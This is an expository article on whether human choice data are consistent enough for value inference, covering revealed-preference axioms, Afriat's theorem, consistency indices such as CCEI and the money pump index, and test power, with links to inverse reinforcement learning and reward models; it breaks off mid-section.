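# Is Human Choice Data Consistent Enough to Infer Values From?

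## What does it mean for choices to be rationalizable?

Value inference means using people's choices or judgements to estimate what they value. Economists infer a household's tastes from its purchases and use them to predict what the household will buy when prices change. AI researchers infer what people want a machine to do by watching people act or asking them which of two outputs is better, because these wants have proved very hard to write down as explicit rules.

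Both groups need the choices to fit some stable ranking of the options. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over juice on Tuesday and juice over tea on Wednesday. No ranking of the three drinks fits all three choices. An algorithm can still output a ranking, but it will contradict at least one of them. The choices alone do not show which one was a mistake, or whether any was, since the person may like variety.

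Economists call a person's choices rationalizable if maximizing a single utility function would have produced them. They have worked out exactly which patterns of choice have this property, and they can test for it without knowing anyone's tastes in advance.

### Purchases as comparisons

A preference relation ranks options. Economists usually assume it is complete (of any two options, one ranks at least as high as the other) and transitive (if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z). A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same ranking as 1, 10 and 1,000.

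The classic tests use shopping, because prices make a single choice very informative. Each option is a bundle, meaning a quantity of each good, such as 2 apples and 4 loaves, written (2,4). The budget line is the set of bundles that cost exactly the amount spent at the given prices. Someone who buys a bundle on the line has turned down every other bundle on it and every cheaper bundle below it.

When a person buys a bundle x at prices p, the bundle costs p·x (each price times its quantity, added up). If another bundle y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), then x is "directly revealed preferred" to y. The preference is strict if y would have cost strictly less, because the person could have bought y and spent the change on a little more of something. Anyone who likes having more would prefer that larger bundle to y, and x ranks at least as high as the larger bundle because the person chose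 x when they could have afforded either. Chains of these relations give indirect revealed preference. For example, if x is directly revealed preferred to y in one purchase and y to z in another, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, even if z was too expensive when the person bought x.

Two purchases are enough for a contradiction. Suppose that on the first trip an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and a person buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for 10. A basket of 4 apples and 2 loaves would have cost 8. On the second trip an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and the person buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 10, when the first basket would have cost 8. Each time, the person bought more of the more expensive good and could have had the other basket with money left over. No utility function that rises with quantity can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each basket strictly above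 the other.

### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

That shopper violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, usually shortened to WARP. A person satisfies it if no two different bundles are each directly revealed preferred to the other. Checking pairs is not enough, though, because a contradiction can run through three or more purchases without showing up in any two of them. Take three goods and three trips:

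| Prices | Bundle bought (cost) | Cost of (1,0,1) | Cost of (1,1,0) | Cost of (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | (1,0,1) (4) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| (3,1,2) | (1,1,0) (4) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| (2,3,1) | (0,1,1) (4) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

On the first trip, the person chose (1,0,1) over (1,1,0), which was cheaper. They chose (1,1,0) over (0,1,1) on the second trip and (0,1,1) over (1,0,1) on the third. These choices form a cycle, as in the tea, coffee and juice example, so no ranking fits them. They still pass the weak axiom because no two trips conflict. Whenever the person chose one bundle over another, they could not afford the chosen bundle on the trip when they bought the other.

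The strong axiom (SARP) covers this case. A person satisfies it if their choices contain no cycle of any length among different bundles. Its drawback is that it doesn't allow for ties. Suppose two goods each cost 1, and a person with 10 to spend buys (5,5) one week and (6,4) the next. Each bundle was affordable when the person bought the other, so the choices violate both the strong and weak axioms. But they aren't irrational, since the person may be indifferent between the two bundles.

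The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, fixes this by counting a cycle as a violation only if it contains a strict preference. If R means "directly revealed preferred" and P is the strict version, a dataset satisfies GARP when it contains no sequence x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K with x_K P x₁. The indifferent shopper passes, and the two-trip and three-trip shoppers fail. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that the strong axiom is the right condition for a person who has exactly one best bundle on every budget, while GARP is right for a person who may have several.

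Paul Samuelson proposed the weak axiom in 1938, hoping to rebuild the theory of demand on observed choice instead of utility. He showed that a consumer with well-behaved preferences would satisfy it, but left open whether satisfying it was enough to imply such preferences. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which is enough. But economists never observe what a person would buy at every possible price. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), a discussion paper published in a journal in 1967, gave a condition that applies to finite lists of purchases. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) restated this condition as GARP and showed how to test real data with it, without assuming a particular formula for utility.

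### Afriat's theorem

Suppose an economist has a list of T purchases, each with its prices pₜ and the bundle xₜ that the person bought. By Afriat's theorem the following statements are equivalent, so that if one is true of the list, all four are:

1. Some preference relation fits every purchase, and under it a person can always do better with some small change to any bundle.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
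3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits every purchase.

In the third statement, uₜ is the utility of purchase t, and λₜ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the person at the time. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t on trip t. So bundle s can be better than bundle t by at most what that extra money was worth. If bundle s was cheaper on trip t, the term is negative and bundle s has to be worse.

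The inequalities fail for the apple and loaf shopper. On each trip, the bundle bought on the other trip would have cost 2 less than the one the shopper chose, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now change the second purchase. At prices (2,1) the person buys (1,8), still for 10. The old bundle (2,4) would have cost 8, so (1,8) is strictly preferred to it. But on the first trip (1,8) would have cost 17, far over budget, so nothing points the other way. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 7λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Setting both λs to 1, u₁ to 0 and u₂ to 5 satisfies them, and Afriat's construction turns those numbers into a utility function. With a apples and b loaves, it is

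U(a,b) = the smaller of (a + 2b − 10) and (2a + b − 5).

On the first budget, a + 2b is at most 10, so utility can't exceed 0, and (2,4) reaches 0. On the second, 2a + b is at most 10, so utility can't exceed 5, and (1,8) reaches 5. Both purchases are the best available. (Any value of u₂ from 2 to 7 would have worked as well, an early sign that many utilities fit the same data.)

The procedure scales easily. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) notes that a standard algorithm can check GARP on N purchases in a number of steps proportional to N³, and that the inequalities in the third statement can be solved by routine linear programming.

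### Why "some utility function" is a weak demand

The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the economist can choose any utility function that rises with quantity, and can choose it after seeing the data. The function doesn't have to be one the person would recognize, or resemble anyone else's. For example, someone who always spends their whole budget on the good that comes first in the alphabet passes GARP, because a function that puts nearly all its weight on that good fits every purchase.

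The properties in the fourth statement place no extra restriction on the data. If any preference relation of the kind in the first statement fits the purchases, then so does a continuous, concave and increasing utility function. As Krishnamurthy points out, a finite list of purchases can therefore never show that a person's true utility lacks those properties.

Testing whether choices are rationalizable depends on assuming that people prefer more to less. Without that assumption, Dziewulski and colleagues observe, every dataset is rationalizable, because a constant utility function makes all bundles equally good and every purchase a best one. A dataset can also pass the test because its budget lines hardly cross, which gives the purchases little or no chance to conflict.

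A failure is therefore more striking than a pass, because it rules out every increasing utility function, provided that the person's tastes didn't change and the records are accurate. But the test has only two outcomes, so one careless purchase in fifty counts the same as widespread inconsistency. Researchers also report how far a person is from passing, most often with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), to distinguish these cases.

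### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". An observer sees which action a person takes in each situation, assumes that it was the best one available, and looks for rewards that would make it so. Each observed action yields inequalities requiring its long-run value to be at least as high as that of every alternative. These closely resemble Afriat's inequalities and also have a trivial solution, since a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, just as a constant utility does.

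According to Krishnamurthy, classical IRL starts from an optimal policy and reconstructs the rewards (costs, in that treatment), whereas the revealed preference approach first tests whether the behaviour is consistent with maximizing anything, and only then estimates the utilities that fit. An economist who finds a GARP violation learns that the shopper's choices fail this test, which classical IRL does not include.

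Newer methods allow for human error. A common assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where "value" is the long-run reward the action leads to. When β is zero, the person acts at random, and as β grows, they pick the best action more reliably. This is more forgiving than GARP because it predicts occasional contradictions. It still requires one fixed reward function, with errors that become rarer as they forgo more reward. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that people are often still learning. Their example is a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer's tastes may not have changed, but the early choices are a poor guide to them.

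### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Annotators see a prompt and two candidate responses and say which they prefer. Developers pool these judgements and fit a function that gives every response a single number. They normally make the Bradley-Terry assumption that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

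Demonstrations and comparisons are much the same kind of evidence. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models both as noisy choices from a set of options, with the same parameter β. As β goes to infinity, the noise disappears and every choice implies that the chosen option has at least as much reward as the rejected one, which is the same inference as in revealed preference theory, but without prices.

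Giving each response a single score forces the modeled preferences to be transitive, and Dong and colleagues give a small example in which the annotators' preferences are not. Annotators prefer response A to B two times out of three, B to C two times out of three, and C to A two times out of three. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, each of those splits implies a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps should add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But the gaps are A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A, which add up to zero whatever the scores are. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one on each.

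Pooled votes can form this cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Fitting a reward model to pooled data therefore assumes that the group behaves like one consistent person, which requires more than each annotator being consistent.

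It also assumes something about the strength of preferences that GARP does not. If people prefer A to B by odds of two to one, and B to C by two to one, the scores imply that they prefer A to C by four to one. If annotators prefer A to C only 60 per cent of the time, they still rank the three options consistently, but no set of scores can reproduce all three rates.

### Consistency, description and value

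Three different claims are easy to confuse. The first is that a person's choices are consistent, in the sense of GARP or a similar condition. The second is that a utility function describes those choices. The third is that this function represents what the person values.

Afriat's theorem connects the first claim to the second for choices already on record, though the same function may not describe next month's choices. No theorem connects the second claim to the third. The alphabetical shopper has a utility function in the descriptive sense, but it would be a poor guide to what that person would like as a present. Krishnamurthy's main application is a military radar that adjusts its signal as a drone manoeuvres nearby. The drone's movements are treated as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. The radar can pass Afriat's test, but few people would conclude that it values anything.

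Some economists would say that the third claim adds nothing. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute between behaviourists, for whom a preference is just a pattern in actual or possible choices, and mentalists, for whom it is a state of mind that helps to cause choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, on the behaviourist side, hold that standard economics does not address mental processes. The mentalists' best reply is that choices also depend on beliefs, which can be mistaken. A student picks a degree based on what they expect it to lead to, and they may be wrong. If they are, the choice reflects both their values and their error, and so does a utility function fitted to it.

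The behaviourist position seems adequate for forecasting demand, but much less so for building a system that acts on a person's behalf. Someone who keeps taking the wrong pills from a mislabelled bottle is choosing consistently, and an assistant that reorders the pills because of that pattern harms them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a reward model is "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device", and this caution applies well beyond deep learning.

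Conversely, people with clear values can make choices that look inconsistent. In one of the encyclopedia entry's examples, a dinner guest offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing politely takes nothing, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. The guest chooses nothing over the apple in the first case and the apple over nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom. In another example, a visitor happily stays for tea but leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the host from the offer.

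Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used cases of this kind to argue that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". The apple and loaf shopper could be an example. Buying more of whichever good is more expensive looks foolish if quality doesn't vary, but it is sensible for someone who takes a high price as a sign of quality.

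Describing the options more fully resolves the polite guest's apparent inconsistency, because "the last apple" and "an apple, with an orange left for someone else" then count as different options. But if every option's description includes its full menu and prices, no option ever appears twice, so no two choices can conflict and everyone passes the test. A consistency test can therefore detect inconsistency only after someone has decided which differences between situations ought to matter to the person, and that decision is already partly a judgement about what the person values.

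Applied researchers mostly do not wait for this to be settled. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature that uses consistency scores as a proxy for how well people decide and links them to education, income and wealth. That may be reasonable where the stakes are money and the options are simple, since a person who violates GARP could have bought a basket they ranked at least as high for less money. But this argument assumes that the person cared only about the baskets, which Sen says their choices cannot establish.

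## How is the size of a violation measured?

A single violation is enough to fail GARP, and each new purchase can conflict with any earlier one, so the test gets harder to pass as the data grow. Echenique, Lee and Shum point out in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011) that errors in the recorded prices can also produce violations, even when the shopper's choices are consistent.

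The simplest remedy is to count the violations. Some researchers still report counts beside the CCEI, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) does for an experiment on choice under uncertainty. But a single odd choice can create many violations. In *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) give an example with four purchases, one of which conflicts directly with two others. The purchases contain six different cycles, and dropping that one purchase removes them all.

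### Shrinking the budgets

Sydney Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index in the early 1970s. It relaxes GARP by ignoring comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper than the chosen one. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, explains that this makes sense because an observer can be fairly sure that a person preferred what they bought if the rejected bundle cost much less, but less sure if it cost almost as much.

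To calculate the index, pick a number e between 0 and 1. A bundle x bought at prices p now counts as directly revealed preferred to y only if

p·y ≤ e × p·x,

which means that the person could have bought y with a share e of the money they spent. The preference is strict if y would have cost strictly less than that. At e = 1 this is ordinary GARP, and at e = 0 the comparisons disappear and everyone passes. The CCEI is the highest e at which the choices pass (or, where the choices fail at exactly that value, the value below which they pass).

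The apple and loaf shopper spent 10 on each trip and could have bought the other trip's basket for 8. At e = 0.9 the shrunken budgets are 9, so each basket still counts as strictly preferred to the other. At e = 0.8 the budgets are 8, exactly what the other trip's basket would have cost, so neither preference is strict. The shopper's CCEI is therefore 0.8. A computer can find this value quickly by repeatedly halving the range that must contain it, which helps explain why the CCEI is the most popular index.

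### Four other indices

The Houtman-Maks index is the share of choices in the largest subset that satisfies GARP. The apple and loaf shopper has to lose one purchase out of two, so the index is 1/2. Varian objects that this method throws out a purchase even if it violates GARP by a tiny amount. On the other hand, it needs no prices. The person who chose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea scores 2/3, and the same calculation works for judgements about AI outputs. (The swaps index, which counts the better options that a person passed over, doesn't need prices either.)

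Varian's own approach keeps the shrinking budgets but lets each purchase t have its own share eₜ. Varian reported the whole list of shares, which shows where the trouble is, much as residuals do in a regression. Researchers now often reduce the list to one number. In the version that Krishnamurthy gives, the Varian index is the highest average

(e₁ + … + e_T) / T

at which the choices pass the relaxed test. For the apple and loaf shopper, it is enough to shrink one budget to just under 0.8 and leave the other alone, so the index is 0.9.

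The money pump index asks how much a trader could earn from the person's inconsistency. Imagine that the trader buys the apple-heavy basket on the first trip for 8 and the loaf-heavy basket on the second trip for 8, then sells each to the shopper on the trip when the shopper paid 10 for it. The profit is 4 on total spending of 20, so the index is 0.2. For a cycle of purchases 1 to K, the formula is

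[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + p_K·(x_K − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + p_K·x_K].

Echenique, Lee and Shum stress that the trader is fictional and that the profit only measures how serious the violation is. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) prove that the money a trader could extract from a consumer equals a measure of how far the consumer falls short of maximizing utility.

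A dataset can contain many cycles, each with its own money pump index. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives a three-purchase example in which three cycles have indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, with a mean of about 0.19. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, too many to check one by one. Computing the exact mean is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Researchers often average over short cycles only, and Chen and colleagues use cycles of two purchases. Kader instead samples cycles so that the estimate converges on the true mean. On a set of supermarket records, the estimates were close to the results from cycles of up to four purchases, so using only short cycles seems to introduce little error there.

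Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure the cheapest way to remove every violation by ignoring some of the revealed preferences. Ignoring the preference for bundle s over bundle t costs pₛ·(xₛ − xₜ), the money that the person would have saved by buying t instead. If B is a set of preferences whose removal leaves no violation, the minimum cost index is

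the smallest possible total of pₛ·(xₛ − xₜ) over the pairs in B, divided by total spending.

Removing just one of the two preferences makes the apple and loaf shopper's choices consistent. That costs 2 out of 20, so the index is 0.1. Like the exact Houtman-Maks index, the minimum cost index is hard to compute in general, although Kader notes that modern integer programming software can usually compute both quickly.

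### One large mistake or many small ones

These indices can rank people's consistency differently. Suppose two shoppers, Nora and Tom, each make ten purchases, spending 10 each time. The purchases come in pairs, and prices fall so sharply from one pair to the next that neither shopper could have afforded a later pair's basket at an earlier pair's prices, so conflicts can arise only within a pair. Nora contradicts herself in only one pair, but by a wide margin, since on each trip the basket she bought on the other trip would have cost only 5. Tom contradicts himself in all five pairs, but only slightly, since the other basket would always have cost 9.

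| Index | Apple and loaf shopper | Nora | Tom | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Tom |
| Houtman-Maks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Nora |
| Varian (average) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| Money pump (mean) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Tom |
| Minimum cost | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Tie |

(Higher is better for the first three indices and worse for the last two.)

Nora's CCEI is low because all ten budgets have to shrink until her one bad conflict disappears. Tom could repeat his small contradiction a thousand times without lowering his CCEI. Repetition doesn't change the mean money pump index either, because it averages over violations and leaves out consistent purchases. Dean and Martin designed the minimum cost index to reflect both the number of violations and their severity. In this example, removing five small violations costs exactly as much as removing one large one.

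*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives a similar example with two people who switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses the second set in one period out of ten, and Bob uses it in five. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, although a single utility function explains nine of Alice's ten choices and only five of Bob's. Echenique also cites evidence that low CCEI scores in real data often come from a single observation.

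The best index depends on what causes the errors. If Nora's bad pair comes from a moment of inattention or a data entry error, the Houtman-Maks index is the most informative, because nearly all her choices are still good evidence of her tastes. But if Tom is choosing between baskets he likes almost equally, his many contradictions waste little of his money, and the CCEI describes him better.

### What a CCEI of 0.95 means

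Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain that if a person scores 0.95, there is an increasing utility function under which every bundle they bought is at least as good as any bundle that was more than 5 per cent cheaper. But under any well-behaved utility function, there is at least one purchase on which the person could have saved about 5 per cent or more and been just as well off.

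Applied papers often shorten this to the claim that the person wastes 5 per cent of their income. Echenique objects that the bound may apply to only one purchase, and that waste has to be relative to some goal. It can't be relative to the person's utility function, because no utility function fits the choices.

Suppose that in the apple and loaf example, the shopper instead spends all 10 on apples on the second trip and gets 5. That basket would have cost 5 on the first trip, and the first basket would still have cost 8 on the second. The CCEI is still 0.8, because shrinking the second budget to just under 8 is enough to break the cycle. But buying each basket on the other trip would have cost a total of 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35 per cent. Echenique uses this example, in different units, to argue that the CCEI does not measure waste in the everyday sense.

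Polisson and Quah would not count that saving as waste. Their example is a person who buys one unit each of two foods when they each cost 1, and two units of each when they each cost 2. Swapping the two purchases would cut total spending from 10 to 8, yet the choices satisfy GARP. The second purchase might be for a holiday, when the person wants to eat more even though food is expensive. The CCEI depends on whether the person could have done equally well for less on a given occasion. Polisson and Quah see no problem with interpreting the index this way, and Echenique recommends their wording, so the dispute on this point is mostly about loose language in applied work.

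Another interpretation draws on the just-noticeable difference, a term from psychology for the smallest difference a person can detect, such as between two weights held in the hand. Paweł Dziewulski showed in 2020 that a CCEI below 1 can arise when people have stable preferences but can't tell similar bundles apart. On this view, someone with a score of 0.95 contradicts themselves because some options seem the same to them, and the contradictions don't show that they want different things at different times. The score alone can't establish this, because changing tastes, carelessness and badly recorded prices can all produce the same number.

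A person can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate GARP. Suppose someone buys 5 apples and 5 loaves when each item costs 1, and could have bought 8 apples and 2 loaves for the same money. Later an apple costs 2 and a loaf 1, and the person buys 8 apples and 2 loaves for 18, when the first basket would have cost 15. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the first budget even slightly removes the violation, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is 3/28, or about 0.11. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) calls an index accurate if only rationalizable data get a perfect score, and shows that many standard indices fail this requirement, though the failure is usually minor.

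Comparing people's scores raises further problems. Echenique constructs a consumer who alternates between two sets of tastes, and then moves the two sets further apart. This raises the consumer's CCEI from about 0.42 to 0.5, so the consumer looks more rational even though their tastes are less stable. The choice of units also matters, because a rich household that wastes 2 per cent of its budget may lose more money than a poor one that wastes 5 per cent. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that correlations between rationality and characteristics such as education or income can change sign when researchers measure inefficiency in dollars instead of percentages, although this happens less with experimental data.

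### Where the cut-offs come from

Many studies use a cut-off to sort people into those who are close enough to consistent and those who aren't. *Are consumers rational* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reports that most papers set the CCEI cut-off at 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, with no consensus about which is right. Varian used 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons". The number resembles the 5 per cent significance level in statistics, but a CCEI isn't a probability.

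The 0.90 cut-off has a somewhat better justification. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv adopted it in 2007 because most randomly generated choices in their experiment scored lower. This supports using it in their experiment, but random choices score differently on other sets of budgets. Cherchye and colleagues instead use a permutation test to calculate a separate cut-off for each person.

Echenique, Lee and Shum assume that the consumer is rational and test whether errors in the recorded prices could account for the money pump. This is a proper statistical test, but the researcher has to know or guess how large the price errors are, and has to assume that an extra dollar was worth the same to the consumer on every trip. The test also requires evidence to conclude that the consumer is irrational, whereas Cherchye and colleagues require evidence to conclude that the consumer is close to rational.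 A noisy dataset could easily provide too little evidence for either conclusion.

### Measuring departures from the right trade-off

Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen measure violations without shrinking budgets. Suppose an apple costs as much as two loaves, but a person would give up three loaves for one more apple. They should keep buying more apples until the rate at which they are willing to trade loaves for apples equals the price ratio. Economists call this rate the marginal rate of substitution (MRS) and the equality a first-order condition.

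De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, allow the two to differ. They look for a utility function under which, at every purchase and for every pair of goods,

1 − ε ≤ MRS / price ratio ≤ 1 / (1 − ε).

Their FOC-Departure Index (FDI) is the smallest ε for which such a function exists, again as a limit. It is 0 for consistent choices and rises towards 1 as the trade-offs get further from the prices.

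The FDI is easy to calculate for two goods and two conflicting purchases. The apple and loaf shopper went from 2 apples and 4 loaves to 4 apples and 2 loaves, giving up one loaf for each extra apple. An apple cost half a loaf on the first trip and two loaves on the second, so the shopper's exchange rate of one differs from both price ratios by a factor of 2. The FDI is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the shopper instead buys 5 apples and nothing else on the second trip, they give up 4 loaves for 3 apples, a rate of 4/3. This differs from the second trip's price ratio by a factor of only 1.5, so the FDI falls to 1/3. The same change leaves the CCEI at 0.8 and raises the money pump index from 0.2 to 0.35. The shopper has therefore become more consistent according to the FDI, less consistent according to the money pump index, and neither according to the CCEI.

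De Clippel and Rozen give several reasons for preferring their index. They prove that, for a pair of goods, it is essentially the only way to rank these discrepancies that meets a few mild requirements and doesn't depend on units, such as gallons or quarts for milk and dollars or cents for prices. The index also fits plausible causes of error, such as coupons missing from the price records, fruit that was riper than usual, or a shopper who misjudges prices. And it still works when the budget line isn't straight, as with progressive taxes, where it is unclear what shrinking the budget by 10 per cent would mean.

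The case for looking at trade-offs is strongest when researchers want to test a specific theory instead of utility maximization in general. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2018) studies expected utility, the theory that people rank gambles by the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two accounts pays out. A dollar in account A costs 2 tokens, and a dollar in account B costs 1. Someone with 12 tokens puts 5 dollars in A and 2 in B. Swapping the amounts would have given them the same gamble for 9 tokens. No risk-averse expected utility maximizer would do this, but a single choice can't violate GARP, so the person's CCEI is 1.

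Echenique, Imai and Saito argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to correct violations of expected utility, because the theory restricts the slope of the budget line at a person's choice, not its level. They measure how much the person's beliefs, utilities or perceived prices would have to change for the choice to fit the theory. In the coin flip example, the person would have to act as if account A were at least twice as likely to pay as account B. Apart from its scale, this measure is the same as the FDI for risk-averse expected utility. In defense of the CCEI, Polisson and Quah point out that researchers can also compute it for narrower theories, including expected utility, by finding how much the budgets must shrink before a function of that type fits.

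A drawback of the trade-off approach is that it normally assumes people prefer mixtures to extremes, so that a bundle that can't be improved by a small change can't be improved by a large one either. Without this assumption, every dataset would get a perfect score, because one can always draw a utility function with the right slopes at a finite number of points. De Clippel and Rozen show that their index doesn't need the assumption if researchers interpret all errors as mistakes about prices, but this interpretation rules out some of the other explanations of errors that make the index attractive.

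The FDI is never smaller than 1 minus the CCEI, so a person whose trade-offs are nearly right must also have a high CCEI, but a high CCEI doesn't guarantee that the trade-offs are nearly right. De Clippel and Rozen calculated both measures for 1,182 adults who had each made 25 choices between risky portfolios. The two measures were strongly correlated, but they gave different rankings of who was more rational for about 15 per cent of all pairs of participants.

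## How easily would random choices pass the test?

A person can get a perfect score on any of these indices because their tastes are stable, or because their budgets left almost no room for a contradiction. Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, observe that when data satisfy the restrictions, it is hard to know whether this is a triumph for the theory or a warning that "almost anything goes". Researchers usually address this by working out how often someone with no preferences would pass.

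### A shopper with no preferences

In 1962 Gary Becker described a consumer who picks a point on the budget line at random, to show that some familiar patterns in demand don't require rational consumers. Suppose someone with $10 spends a random share of it on apples, half on average. They will buy an average of 5 apples when an apple costs $1 and 2.5 when it costs $2. Their average demand falls as the price rises, even though they have no preferences.

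In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed using a consumer who chooses at random as a benchmark. The researcher generates many sets of random choices from the budgets that a real person faced and calculates the fraction of sets that violate GARP. That fraction is the test's power, the probability that it detects random choices.

For the two budgets of the apple and loaf shopper, power can be worked out by hand. On the first trip an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2. If the shopper spends a share s of their 10 on apples, they get 10s apples and 5(1 − s) loaves. On the second trip, when the prices are reversed, that basket would have cost

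2 × 10s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 15s,

which is less than 10 only if s is below 1/3. By the same calculation, the second basket would have been affordable on the first trip only if the shopper spent less than 1/3 of the second budget on loaves. A violation requires both. If the shopper draws each share uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Random choosers therefore pass 89 per cent of the time. If the researcher only asks for a CCEI of at least 0.9, each share has to fall below 4/15 for the shopper to fail, and random choosers pass 93 per cent of the time.

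### More choices, and budgets that cross

The obvious remedy is to collect more choices. Suppose the shopper faces each of the two budgets k times and chooses at random every time. They violate GARP if at least one of their k choices on each budget falls in the risky region, which has probability

[1 − (2/3)ᵏ]².

| Number of choices | Power | Random choosers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 89% |
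| 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% |

The shopper's choices can contradict each other only because the two budget lines cross. Suppose instead that the shopper has 25 to spend on the second trip. Any basket that costs 25 at the second trip's prices would have cost at least 12.50 at the first trip's, so the shopper couldn't have afforded it with the 10 they had then. No choices can produce a contradiction, so the test's power stays at zero even if the two trips are repeated a thousand times. Real purchase records can look like this when incomes grow while relative prices hardly move.

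Small price changes cause a different problem, because they make every violation small. Suppose the two prices are 1 and 1.1 on the first trip, and 1.1 and 1 on the second, with 10 to spend each time. Random choosers now violate GARP 23 per cent of the time, about twice as often as before, but even a shopper who spends everything on the more expensive good both times has a CCEI of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a cut-off of 0.90, the test therefore has no power, and the average CCEI on such budgets will be high whatever people choose.

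### Predictive success

A pass rate is informative only in comparison with the rate for random choosers. Beatty and Crawford therefore adopted a measure that the game theorist Reinhard Selten had defended in 1991:

predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power).

It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means almost everyone passes a test that random choosers almost always fail. Zero means real people pass as often as random choosers, and a negative value means they pass less often.

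If 95 per cent of people passed the test with two budgets, predictive success would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 60 per cent passed with 20 choices, it would be 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. The second result would be much better evidence that utility maximization describes people, despite the lower pass rate. Beatty and Crawford, who applied the measure to a panel of Spanish households, report that it can "radically" change how well the theory seems to perform.

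The measure can't exceed the test's power, so its highest possible value on the two budgets is 0.11, which it would reach if everyone passed. A value of 0.06 is more than half of that, so it reflects a weak test more than inconsistent choices. With a sample of 100 people, chance variation in the pass rate alone also gives the 0.06 a margin of error of about 0.04 either way.

More importantly for value inference, predictive success describes a group, so a high value doesn't identify the members whose choices are worth fitting a utility function to.

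### Shuffling a person's own choices

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2025), in *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, test people one at a time. Their null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data refute it, is that the person chooses at random. "At random" here means that the person draws the proportions of their basket from some distribution, independently each time, without regard to prices or the size of the budget. The distribution can take any form, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that it is uniform. The test then works as follows:

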